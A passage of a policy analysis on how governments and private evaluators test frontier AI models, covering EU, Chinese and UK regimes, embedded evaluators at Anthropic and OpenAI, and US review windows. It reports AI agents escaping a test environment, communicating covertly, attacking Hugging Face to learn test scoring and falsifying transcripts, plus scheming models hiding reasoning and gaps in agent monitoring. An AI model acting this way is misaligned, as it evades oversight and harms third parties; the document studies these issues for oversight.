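Under the Code, developers that use outside evaluators should give them fairly deep access, including to the model's activations, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safety measures. These evaluators work with the developer and not for the Commission, so the Code alone does not create government testing.

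But the AI Office is starting to supervise the evaluators. In July 2026 it showed experts from 19 organisations a draft system for scoring evaluators' qualifications and independence. Evaluators should be free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October. The office has also planned a workshop on embedded evaluators for January 2027. The Commission's *Call for participants* asks who should grade them, what they should be able to publish, and whether they need rotation or cooling-off periods.

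### Has the EU used its powers?

The European Commission's enforcement powers over these models began on August 2, 2026. It can fine a company up to 3% of its global annual turnover and order it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission describes compliance talks with developers as the "first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for cases where talks are not enough.

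The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. They went to more than 30 AI companies worldwide (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Many concerned copyright and training data. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes others about security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release.

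On November 6 the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models had escaped from test environments. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the companies had reported incidents but the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She said the Commission always starts with requests for information but can also open investigations, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

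The Commission has used its power to ask questions, but it has not publicly used Article 92 to test a model. Its questions may lead to a test, because unsatisfactory answers are one of the legal grounds for an evaluation. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter in which three civil society groups argue that the strictest obligations depend on what developers declare about themselves and that the EU should build the capacity to check these claims.

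The Commission is cautious for practical and political reasons. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The Commission also faces pressure from Washington. After the EU announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies, Soares reports. A forced evaluation of an American frontier model could provoke a similar reaction.

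### China's assessment and filing

China has a compulsory check before launch. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, cover services offered to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must complete a security assessment and file with the authorities. Officials have applied this requirement broadly to public chatbots. The measures exempt organisations that develop or use models without offering them to the public, so a company can train a very capable model and use it internally without filing.

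The Cyberspace Administration of China, which also oversees internet censorship, runs the system. A launch normally goes through these steps:

1. The developer assesses its own service against a technical standard, or hires an outside firm to do it.
2. It submits the results to the administration's provincial office, which reviews them and tests the service.
3. The national office reviews the case and, if it is satisfied, completes the filing.

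China delegates part of this testing, but officials also run their own tests, sometimes on the company's premises. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that a team from the Cyberspace Administration of China had audited a Hangzhou AI company in its conference room. An employee said the company failed at first without a clear explanation and took months to pass. By the end of March 2025, 346 services had completed the filing.

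China's cybersecurity standards committee issued the first version of the technical standard in February 2024, and a national standard replaced it in November 2025. The 2024 document lists 31 risks in five groups. The most important group, violations of "core socialist values", includes subversion, separatism, terrorism and pornography. The other four cover discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive services such as medicine.

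The 2024 document sets numerical pass marks. Testers draw at least 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The service must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse. To stop developers from passing by making the service refuse everything, the document limits refusals to 5% on another set of questions it should answer, including some on Chinese politics, history and culture. The document also calls for checks on samples of the training data.

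### Why a content test is not a capability test

China's assessment examines a finished product with its filters on. A developer can pass by adding better filters, even if the underlying model is very good at hacking. A test for dangerous capabilities, by contrast, works best on a version of the model with its safeguards off.

The two kinds of test overlap a little. A content test could include a question about making explosives, and a refusal would be useful evidence about the service's safeguards, though not about what the model knows.

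Under China's 2024 document, developers should watch for models that might deceive people, copy themselves, or help with malicious software and biological or chemical weapons, but it sets no test or pass mark for any of these. Outside the filing system, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based consultancy, published a voluntary framework in July 2025 for managing risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control. The laboratory tested a range of models against it.

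### The three systems compared

| | Legal right to test | Who tests before release | Main subject | Possible result of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | None | UK AISI, by agreement with the developer | Dangerous capabilities, safeguards and model behaviour | Fixes that the developer chooses to make |
| European Union | Yes, though its reach before release is unclear | Developers and outside evaluators | Systemic risks | Fines, required changes or removal from the market |
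| China | Yes, for services offered to the public | Developers or firms they hire, then officials | Forbidden content | No public launch |

Britain's main weakness is that it can lose access to the models. Its tests have found faults that developers then fixed, so a tester can be useful without legal power. But the institute cannot demand access to the model that worries it most, which in September 2026 may well have been Mythos 5.1. A law could change developers' incentives by making testing a condition of selling in Britain, but it would not settle a conflict in which the American government told a company there to withhold a model and Britain told it to hand the model over.

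The EU's rules should give the Commission better access to models than most voluntary agreements provide, but the Commission has yet to show that it can use this access to test models well and quickly enough to affect their release. Hiring experienced evaluators would be faster than training its own, but it would still need enough expertise of its own to decide what to ask for and to recognise a poor evaluation.

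The Chinese government can already delay a launch, and developers are used to waiting for approval. Adding tests for dangerous capabilities would still be a big change. Officials would need different specialists and versions of the models without filters, and they would have to examine some models before companies used them internally. They would also have to decide how to handle open-weight models, because the current rules govern public services, and people who download a model can use it outside those services.

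## Does a tester have to work inside the company to see enough?

A tester outside the company can measure most of a finished model's capabilities. But some risks depend on how the company trained the model, what its staff use it for and how closely they supervise it, and testing the finished model reveals little about these. Judging those risks requires close to the access an employee has. Companies have so far given that access mainly to private evaluators working in their offices, though they could provide much of it remotely.

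### What a test of the finished model misses

Outside testing usually comes late. OpenAI has let outside teams test pre-release versions of its models since GPT-4, and for GPT-5 it arranged tests of hacking, laboratory planning, deception and long-running autonomous work. In tests like these, evaluators typically get the model but not its training history or the company systems around it.

The case for examining a model before training ends is clearest for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developer did not intend. *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026), by Apollo Research, a private evaluator that specialises in this problem, argues that a scheming model can pass a test of the final checkpoint if it does nothing visibly wrong while people can still stop it and its reasoning is too obscure for testers to work out what it would have done in other circumstances.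 A model might meet both conditions by the end of training but not halfway through. For example, an early version might write openly about gaming its training, and a later one might game it without writing about it.

Apollo therefore wants evaluators to examine the whole training run. The simplest way is to test a series of checkpoints. A deeper inspection would cover the examples and simulated tasks that the model learned from. Evaluators could also review the developer's record of what it changed when something went wrong. For example, a developer that notices alarming reasoning might train the model on nicer-looking reasoning. Doing this once may be sensible, but after many rounds the model may just have learned to hide what it is doing. The finished model would look fine, and evaluators would need the record to find out how it got that way.

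There is some evidence that relevant behaviour changes during training. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, by Charnock and colleagues at the research organisation GovAI, cites a study of OpenAI's o3 in which the rate of the model's remarks about being tested rose from 2% to over 20% during one part of its training. But this doesn't show a dangerous tendency appearing and then becoming hidden. Apollo says it is very uncertain how often that would happen, and that nobody has yet seen a scheming model of this kind emerge outside experiments. Some scheming might also be undetectable at every stage of training. Apollo hopes to carry out these assessments, so it would benefit from demand for them.

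A related problem is that models can recognise tests, as UK AISI has already found in its sabotage scenarios. For this reason, Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need deeper access, including white-box access. In an early account of its approach, UK AISI also favoured testing models more than once, such as when a model in training overtakes the previous best or when a developer connects a released model to new tools.

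The GovAI paper extends the argument to a company's internal use of its models, which may run with fewer restrictions than they do for customers. The risk depends on what the models can access and whether anyone would notice them misbehaving. Two companies could use the same model with very different precautions, and a remote test of the model would give the same result for both. A developer could build a copy of its internal systems for outsiders to test, but the testers would struggle to confirm that the copy was accurate, and the real systems change constantly. A model that the company never plans to release may not get a pre-deployment test at all.

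### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in an internal hacking test escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with each other without permission and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to find out how the test was scored.

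About 95% of these agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so it was never due for a pre-deployment test. The other 5% or so were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI did release, and which had already been through a pre-deployment test by METR (2026), working from outside the company, only weeks earlier. The danger came partly from the setting. Tens of thousands of agents were running at once, some for days and on impossible tasks, and they found a way to reach one another. A test of a single model working alone would be unlikely to reproduce this.

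The incident is good evidence that pre-deployment tests miss something, but weaker evidence that an embedded evaluator would have prevented it. OpenAI's staff had all the access they needed, and the attack still happened. An evaluator whose only job was to look for such problems might have asked about the set-up beforehand, but nobody has tested this.

### The first embedded assessments

In March 2026, METR carried out the first embedded assessment of an AI company's internal systems. One of its staff spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors the company's own AI agents. Charnock and colleagues report that the evaluator found previously unknown gaps in the monitoring, including one that METR thought would be very hard to spot without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. They also report that Anthropic fixed one of the gaps within a day.

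This is probably the best evidence so far that an insider can find problems an outsider would miss. But it comes from one person working on part of one company's system, and nobody tried the same exercise remotely for comparison. METR's public report describes no formal procedure to follow if Anthropic refused to fix a problem. The results may also go out of date quickly, because companies keep changing their monitoring.

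The second assessment was the investigation of the Hugging Face incident. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, worked at OpenAI for six days instead of the planned two, spread over three visits between July 29 and August 16. OpenAI invited them back once to clear up questions about the data and run more experiments, and again to give them more complete records. They started with about 285 agent transcripts and ended with about 1,300.

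Being there helped in other ways too. An OpenAI researcher worked with the team to check almost 19 million computer records outside its main dataset. Several researchers also told the team that the models had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May, well before the period under investigation. The team might never have thought to request a document about this.

But even in OpenAI's offices, the team did not have an employee's freedom. OpenAI set the dates the team could investigate, and the scope excluded earlier incidents in training, a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, and the company's planned fixes. Charnock and colleagues add that the investigators could not question the research model. METR had recently called for much more access. According to The Decoder, it wanted investigators to be able to search training data for similar incidents and, ideally, to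 run experiments that remove parts of the data to see what caused the behaviour.

The evidence was also incomplete. METR estimates that it had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board, and the agents had falsified small parts of some transcripts. Most transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the team used AI agents for much of the analysis, with roughly $400,000 of free computing credit from OpenAI. These analysis agents made mistakes that took some time to catch. They also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and METR could not rule out that they had misled the team.

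METR could describe the scope and terms of the work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. METR reported that the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise. It also admitted that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stood by its findings.

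### Anthropic's standing arrangement and OpenAI's promise

Both companies have since promised to host embedded evaluators, and Anthropic has started. On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a METR team. The company wants outsiders to examine information it cannot publish for security or commercial reasons, and to publish their conclusions.

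According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Their access excludes customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture (the design of the model's network). Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on the company's risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly question those redactions without revealing what they cover.

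Anthropic also encourages its staff to talk to METR as they would to colleagues working on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The company compared the arrangement to bank regulators stationing inspectors in the largest banks. The comparison is closer for the desks and laptops than for the authority, because METR, unlike a regulator, cannot make Anthropic change anything.

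Other evaluators get less. Anthropic is developing three levels of access:

- **Narrow reviews.** The evaluator investigates a limited subject and needs approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report on these terms.
- **Wider information.** The evaluator sees more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that it can challenge.
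- **Employee-like access.** The evaluator has similar publication rights and can work inside the company's systems. METR is the only one at this level.

"Independent evaluator" can therefore describe an organisation that publishes freely or one that needs the company's permission.

Reuters reported earlier that week that, in negotiations over these terms, Anthropic and OpenAI had wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open. The day before the announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and disclose any redactions and limits on access.

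According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has also promised independent evaluators employee-like access. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI had the right to redact almost any non-public information. If it kept that right, METR would have less freedom to publish there than at Anthropic.

### GovAI's seven design questions

Charnock and colleagues break an embedded assessment down into seven questions and recommend an answer to each.

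| Question | Main options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What do evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal agents; limits on what those agents can do; whether models behave as intended | At least all three |
| How do they gather information? | Company systems; staff; documents | All three, with the access of employees who do similar work |
| How long do they stay? | A fixed period; until they have enough evidence; continuously | Continuously |
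| When do they investigate? | When the developer chooses; on a schedule; after certain events; unannounced | All the time, with targeted investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
| What terms apply? | Rules on access, security, independence and legal protection | Agree on all of them beforehand |
| What do they publish? | Nothing; the fact of the review; a summary; a detailed report | A detailed report at least every three months |
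| Who hears about serious problems? | Nobody in particular; a senior employee; the board; the government | A senior employee responsible for safety, then the board |

The recommendation is for evaluators to stay continuously because companies change their systems so quickly. A fixed visit is easier to plan, but the evaluators may run out of time just as they find something interesting, and nobody is checking the systems between visits. A developer that can choose when to invite evaluators may pick a time when it expects good results. Unannounced visits would reduce this problem, but they are hard to arrange because visitors need vetting, supervision and company computers. The risk of a long stay is that evaluators may grow too close to the people they work with.

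Evaluators need several sources of information because each has weaknesses. Documents can be out of date or flattering. Staff can explain what really happens, but may be careful about what they say to an outsider. Direct tests are harder to dispute, but they can set off false alarms or disrupt real work.

GovAI recommends letting developers redact sensitive information from published reports, but not findings that merely make them look bad. Evaluators would say whether a redaction affected their conclusions. GovAI also discusses an exit clause that would let a developer block publication of the findings and disclose only that the review took place. This might persuade more companies to take part, but it would keep the most important reports from the public.

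Anthropic's terms come fairly close to these recommendations on access and redactions. One difference is the ban on information about model architecture. GovAI wants evaluators to measure whether a new architecture makes a model's reasoning harder to monitor. METR could still test the model's behaviour, but would have more trouble explaining a change without seeing what Anthropic had altered.

GovAI suggests reporting serious problems to government if neither managers nor the board have dealt with them, but as a later addition rather than part of the starting arrangement.

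### What does embedding cost?

Companies probably worry most about losing trade secrets when testers work on site. An evaluator in the office may overhear conversations or see work that has nothing to do with the assessment. Apollo Research distinguishes information that is valuable mainly in bulk, such as training data, from ideas that may fit into a sentence or two, such as a better algorithm. A company can protect bulk information by keeping it on company computers and limiting how much leaves them. Computer security can't stop an evaluator from remembering a short idea, so companies mostly rely on confidentiality agreements to protect such ideas.

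Charnock and colleagues add that companies could bar evaluators from joining a competitor for some time afterwards. With strict enough rules, an evaluator might be less of a risk than an employee who can move straight to a rival. But such rules make it harder to recruit evaluators, who are already scarce.

Companies that allow embedded assessments also take on a legal risk. An evaluator may find that a safety system does not work as the company has claimed, and a court could later demand the evidence. The paper cites Capital One, an American bank that had to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. While embedded assessments are voluntary, a more secretive competitor can avoid this risk. GovAI accepts that assessments will always carry some of it, because an assessment that could never embarrass the company would have little value.

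Finally, embedding takes up staff time. The developer's engineers, lawyers and security staff have to set up and supervise the access. The burden may be heavier for the evaluators, who might have to take people away from pre-deployment tests. GovAI expects the benefits to substantially outweigh these drawbacks. That may be right, but its judgement is based on two short assessments and comparisons with other industries.

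### Can a tester see as much from elsewhere?

GovAI notes that an embedded evaluator could in theory work remotely, with the same access as an employee who works from home. It prefers the office because casual conversations are easier there and the company can better control sensitive material. How much a remote tester sees depends on what the company is willing to provide.

Testers can already get quite deep access remotely. For METR's June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI provided the final checkpoint, a version with safeguards turned off, the model's raw reasoning and answers to a questionnaire about risk. METR had even more access for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let it test their most capable internal models and told it how they used and monitored AI. METR could therefore query unreleased models from outside, which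 the team in OpenAI's offices could not do with the research model in the Hugging Face incident.

Apollo's checkpoint tests would also work remotely. The developer could give evaluators access to a series of checkpoints during training, or run the evaluators' tests itself and send back the results. The first option is more useful because evaluators can follow up on anything odd. They could also examine some training data on computers that the developer controls.

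Remote evaluators have more trouble checking a company's claims about its own practices, such as what share of its agents it monitors, because they cannot easily see what happens in the office. The Frontier Risk Report relied partly on the embedded pilot for its evidence about monitoring. A remote connection can also be a security risk, since anyone who steals an evaluator's password may gain access to the model. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) describe technical safeguards that could protect both evaluators and developers when remote tests go beyond black-box access.

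Testers who work remotely may also need the developer's approval to publish. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol, whereas Anthropic cannot veto the findings of the METR team working in its offices.

Developers do not want to reveal their models and evaluators do not want to reveal their tests, so privacy-preserving evaluation uses technology to try to keep both secret. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that a workable system has to protect both. In one common design, a secure computing environment runs the test on the model and releases only the results that both sides have agreed to share. Edwards (2026) reports in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* that the US center began working on such methods with OpenMined, a non-profit, in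 March 2026.

This could suit a government well, because the developer would not see sensitive test questions. It could also help with training data. Apollo suggests that evaluators could write instructions for an AI model to search the data for signs of scheming, send them to the developer, and receive only the scores. But evaluators would probably need to see some of the raw data to write good instructions. The method works best when they already know what to look for, and it probably would not have found the unexpected remark about message boards at OpenAI. Evaluators would also need proof that the developer had supplied the right model or data.

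A government could instead test the model at its own secure site, such as the classified environments that the US center's agreements already allow for. Officials there can use secret knowledge without revealing it to the developer, and if they receive the model's weights, they can also examine its internal workings. This could be a better way to test for dangerous capabilities than working inside the company.

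Testing a copy of the model at a government site would reveal much less about the company. Officials would have one checkpoint but not the agents, permissions and monitoring around it, and they could not watch staff decide how to respond to a warning. They would see the training history only if the developer sent it. A second copy of the weights gives thieves another target, and the site is expensive to build. Officials would also have to contain the model, which is a serious task given the unsanctioned actions models took in UK AISI's own hacking tests.

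A government that mainly wants to know whether a model can help build a weapon therefore has little reason to put someone in the developer's office. It has a much stronger reason if it wants to know whether the developer controls its own agents. Even then, an insider can miss problems. Charnock and colleagues describe a reward-seeking model at Anthropic that readily joined a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack, although the company's own automated tests had found no severe misalignment.

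### What if the insider is a government official?

Almost all the evidence from inside AI companies comes from private evaluators, who work there under contract. A government official with the same access would have a different legal position.

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution limits searches by the government but generally not by private parties. The Supreme Court ruled in *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978) that federal workplace safety inspectors generally need a warrant if a business refuses to let them in. Closely regulated industries, such as firearms dealing, are exceptions, but frontier AI would be hard to count as one while it has so few federal rules. A resident official would therefore probably need the company's consent or a new law. A company may also feel pressure to consent when the same government can restrict its products, as it did with Anthropic's in June.

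The European Commission is in a stronger legal position, since its rules can already require a developer to grant the same levels of access that its employees have. But the Commission can use these powers only to check compliance or investigate systemic risk, so they suit a specific evaluation better than open-ended monitoring by a permanent official.

An official would also have different legal duties from a private evaluator. Federal employees can face prosecution for disclosing trade secrets without permission, which may protect a company better than an ordinary confidentiality agreement. However, the official's notes would be government records. Freedom-of-information law exempts many business secrets, but other agencies, courts or Congress might still obtain the notes. An official who noticed a possible crime might have to report it. A private evaluator can agree with the company beforehand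 on who will be told about a problem, whereas the government would know from the start what an official found.

Replacing METR with a government employee could bring the government closer to Anthropic but leave the public knowing less. METR can publish its findings about the company and complain openly about redactions. A government employee's superiors would decide what to publish, and the US center has stopped publishing its research.

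Officials' clearest advantage over developers is their access to classified knowledge. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says outside assessment may be particularly helpful in classified or highly specialised areas, where developers may lack data or expertise. But a government weapons expert could not put classified material on a company laptop or explain it to staff without security clearance. This knowledge is easier to use at a government site, which weakens the case for posting such experts to the developer's office.

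Company distrust may be the biggest obstacle. GovAI warns that employees may speak more carefully around any outside evaluator or move sensitive discussions elsewhere, and that companies may be less willing to take part if findings can go straight to the government. Findings by an official from the US center normally would. The center is also part of the Commerce Department, which imposed the June export controls on Anthropic. An engineer who would tell METR about a near miss might not tell someone from that department, and such candour is supposed to be one of the main benefits of having a tester inside the company.

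## Which arrangement is faster?

Integration probably makes a test quicker to set up and easier to run. It does much less to speed up negotiating terms, reviewing findings or deciding what to do. A separate agency can save most of that setup and running time through a standing agreement and early access to models. Nobody has timed an integrated team and a separate one on the same test, so this comparison relies on reasoning about each stage and a few recorded durations.

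### The stages of a test

A test has seven stages, some of which can overlap. The effects in the last column are estimates.

| Stage | What happens | Likely effect of integration |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | The two sides settle terms on access, secrecy and publication | Slower the first time, because there is more to settle |
| Vetting | Someone checks the testers' backgrounds | Faster only if the same testers stay |
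| Technical set-up | Testers get accounts, computing power and a working model | Much faster |
| Testing | Testers run the model on tasks | Fewer hold-ups, but the runs take just as long |
| Analysis | Testers work out what the results mean | Quicker answers from company staff |
| Developer review | The developer checks for errors and secrets | Possibly slower, because the testers have seen more secrets |
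| Decision | Someone chooses to fix, delay or release the model | None, unless tester and developer decide together |

Negotiating the agreement can take a while. The law firm Ropes & Gray noted in June that the executive order promised to protect developers' intellectual property but left the details to negotiation. The firm advised developers to study the terms before taking part. But a developer can negotiate once and reuse the terms. The US center's agreements with five developers already allow this, and its testers do not work inside the companies.

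Classified work could make a joint team slower. The policy analyst Dean Ball, quoted in thezvi's blog post *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases*, notes that most staff at AI companies have no security clearance. A joint team would have to wait for clearances or keep the developer's uncleared staff out of the classified part of the test.

Integration saves the most time when something goes wrong. An engineer working nearby can explain a strange result or repair a broken connection the same day. When METR found gaps in Anthropic's monitoring, Anthropic fixed one of them within a day. But a simulated attack that takes a model three days will take that long wherever the tester sits. Extra computing power lets testers run more attempts at once, and a developer can supply it remotely.

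### How long have tests taken?

Few testers publish their timetables. These are some of the durations on record:

| Work | Tester | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, before its release in 2025 | UK AISI (government) | Less than a week |
| Anthropic's monitoring of its own agents, 2026 | METR (private) | Three weeks |
| The Hugging Face incident, 2026 | METR and Redwood Research (private) | Six days on site, spread over 19 days |
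| AI's effect on the pace of Anthropic's research, 2026 | METR (private) | 11 weeks |

Only the first was a government test before release, and it was the shortest. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes the longest, an 11-week investigation for which Anthropic gave METR data on training, computing power and unreleased models, as well as interviews with staff. METR was studying a company rather than testing a model, so the 11 weeks are a poor guide to how long a hacking test would take, but they do show that a hard question can take months even with very good access.

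METR worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, and its report came out on November 5, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Any developer review after the work ended therefore took a week at most. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, saying it could help other developers move faster, so readers have to take more of the report on trust.

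Companies' own testing was a worry in 2025. That April, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days for some models, while OpenAI said that automation had made its testing more efficient. Those reports no longer describe the leading companies well. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a six-week delay to the company's latest model (Johnson 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Anthropic is also limiting its own staff's use of the model, and Amodei said the delay could last longer if safety work had not progressed enough by January.

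Anthropic needs the six weeks mainly to build better safeguards. Six weeks is longer than the whole federal review window, so fixing problems may delay a release longer than the testing that finds them. This is only one case, and the company chose to wait.

### Fourteen, thirty or ninety days?

The main public argument about speed has been over the length of the US review window. The May 2026 draft of the executive order would have given the government up to 90 days with a model. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR. The order President Trump signed in June allows up to 30.

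President Trump had dropped the draft on May 21, hours before he was due to sign it. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) attributes this to his reported concern that it would hold back American companies competing with Chinese models. But The Next Web's *Trump to sign an AI oversight order this week* reports that Steve Bannon and other Trump supporters wanted a mandatory system.

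David Sacks, an investor who advised the White House on AI and opposed the earlier draft, called the shorter window "a game changer" because companies could comply without delaying releases. CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* also quotes him as understanding that the order would apply only to models with a big jump in hacking ability, such as Mythos, and not to every new version. BGR's Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, saw the change as a minor win for the industry because the order kept most of what the industry disliked.

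Ball made the opposite complaint about the 30 days, asking what intelligence agencies could do in that time to make a model safer. They could, for example, find problems for the developer to fix, as UK AISI's red team has done within hours. A month is long enough to find many weaknesses, but it may be too short to show that a model has no others, and the developer may need more time to make the fixes.

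The window also covers only part of the process. Neil Chilson, another policy analyst quoted by thezvi, notes that the order sets no firm deadline for deciding whether a model is covered, or for the government's advice on which partners may have it. A review could start late, and a model could then wait for its partners to be approved. The unpublished framework may contain deadlines for both.

The public has to wait even longer. A wider release typically follows the partner phase, as the law firm Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* explains. If the government took its full 30 days and the partners then had exclusive access for three weeks, the public would get the model 51 days after the review began. But 30 days is the maximum, and a developer can do its own final tests during the review.

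Putting government testers in the developer's office would not solve missing deadlines, because the officials who decide whether a model is covered and which partners get it would still be in Washington.

### How far does AI advance during a review?

A rough way to compare the three windows is by how much AI in general improves while one model waits. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, measure this for METR by "time horizon", the time a skilled human needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. They report that it doubles about every 3.6 months (110 days), so it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/110) over a review of *t* days.

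| Review | Growth in time horizon | A 20-hour horizon becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 1.09 times | 22 hours |
| 30 days | 1.21 times | 24 hours |
| 90 days | 1.77 times | 35 hours |

The 20 hours is only an illustration. The table shows roughly how far the best new models would move ahead of the model under review, which does not improve while it waits. A model that waits 90 days may therefore seem rather old when it is released.

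The growth rate is fairly robust. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans, and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. With a 10% change, time horizons would grow by a factor of between about 1.7 and 1.9 during a 90-day review. The horizons are much less certain than the growth rate, because one kind of systematic error could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The trend also depends somewhat on the choice of tasks, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). METR's original figure, for 2019 to 2025, was a doubling about every seven months. At that pace, horizons would grow by a factor of only 1.34 in 90 days.

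None of these figures measures danger. Most of METR's tasks, such as coding problems, have answers that a computer can check. Models are weaker at tasks that need judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful. Models also do worse on real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses such data to argue that METR's horizons greatly overstate what AI can do in practice.

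The harm a model could do also depends on which tasks it can complete, how good its safeguards are and whether its targets have prepared. A model with twice the time horizon might be no better at making a biological weapon, or it might have learned the one step that previous models always got wrong. The trend is evidence about how quickly test results go out of date, but a government should not use it to decide how long to delay a particular model's release.

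### How many models would be under test at once?

Long reviews also create a queue. The average number of models under test equals the number that arrive each year times the length of a review in years.

Neither the government nor the companies publish how many models are submitted for testing, so this estimate assumes that the five developers with US center agreements each submit six a year, or 30 in total. If each review takes 30 days, an average of about 2.5 models are under test at any time (30 × 30/365). The average is about 7.4 with 90-day reviews and about 1.2 with 14-day reviews.

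Under the same assumptions, each developer would finish a new model every two months, so a 90-day review of one model would still be under way when the next was ready. thezvi similarly writes that 90 days is longer than an entire product cycle. Six models a year may be an underestimate, because Anthropic completed three training runs for unreleased models between July and October, according to The Indian Express, although not every training run leads to a release.

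If Sacks is right that the order covers only big jumps in hacking ability, fewer models would need testing. If each developer submitted two models a year, an average of fewer than one would be under test at any time with a 30-day review, and about 2.5 with a 90-day review.

The average workload understates peak demand, because companies often launch models around the same time as their competitors. If all five developers submitted a model in the same fortnight, a team with enough people to test 2.5 models would have five to test. It would have to hurry, test some models less thoroughly or make some developers wait. Integration would help only if it shortened each review, and it could make the overload worse, because testers stationed at a company with nothing to test cannot easily help at another.

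### Is delay costly?

A developer loses sales while its model's release is delayed, and may lose customers to a competitor that releases sooner. Amodei described Anthropic's delays as costly. Advisers including Sacks have warned that overzealous testing could slow deployment and hinder innovation, whichever agency is in charge, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. If only American companies take part, Chinese ones can use the delay to catch up.

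Delay can also make people less safe. If hospitals and banks have to wait for a review before they can use a new model to defend their software, and a similar model becomes available elsewhere in the meantime, attackers may find the weaknesses in that software first.

Reviews would slow a company more if they restricted internal use of its model. The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026), summarising an Axios report with anonymous sources, says that the framework limits employees' use of a new model during the 30 days. This information is second-hand, and the public cannot read the framework itself. If the report is accurate, a review would slow research even when it did not delay the launch. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace, mostly because of AI, so the company could gain a lot from using its newest model early. However,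 staff could still use the previous model, and a restriction might be sensible for a model that could break out of its test environment.

How much a review sets a developer back depends on whether its competitors must wait too. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would not simply stand by while competitors passed it, and he favours pauses that apply to the whole industry. Requiring the same 30-day review of every American developer would do little to change which of them is ahead, but it would not bind foreign companies. Not all developers see government testing as mainly a burden, and OpenAI has urged officials to preserve the US center's power.

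Testing can start long before a model is ready for release, which is the best reply to the argument about cost. The developer could give the government an early checkpoint, which testers could use to set up their systems, correct faulty tests and look for unexpected abilities. They would repeat the most important tests on later checkpoints, leaving a short final check for the release version. The order allows for this, since developers can ask the White House framework's officials to assess models still under development.

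There is often time for testing between the end of training and release. Anthropic finished training one model in July and had not released it when METR's report came out on November 5, at least three months later. If that gap is typical, even a 90-day review could fit into it, provided testers got access as soon as training ended.

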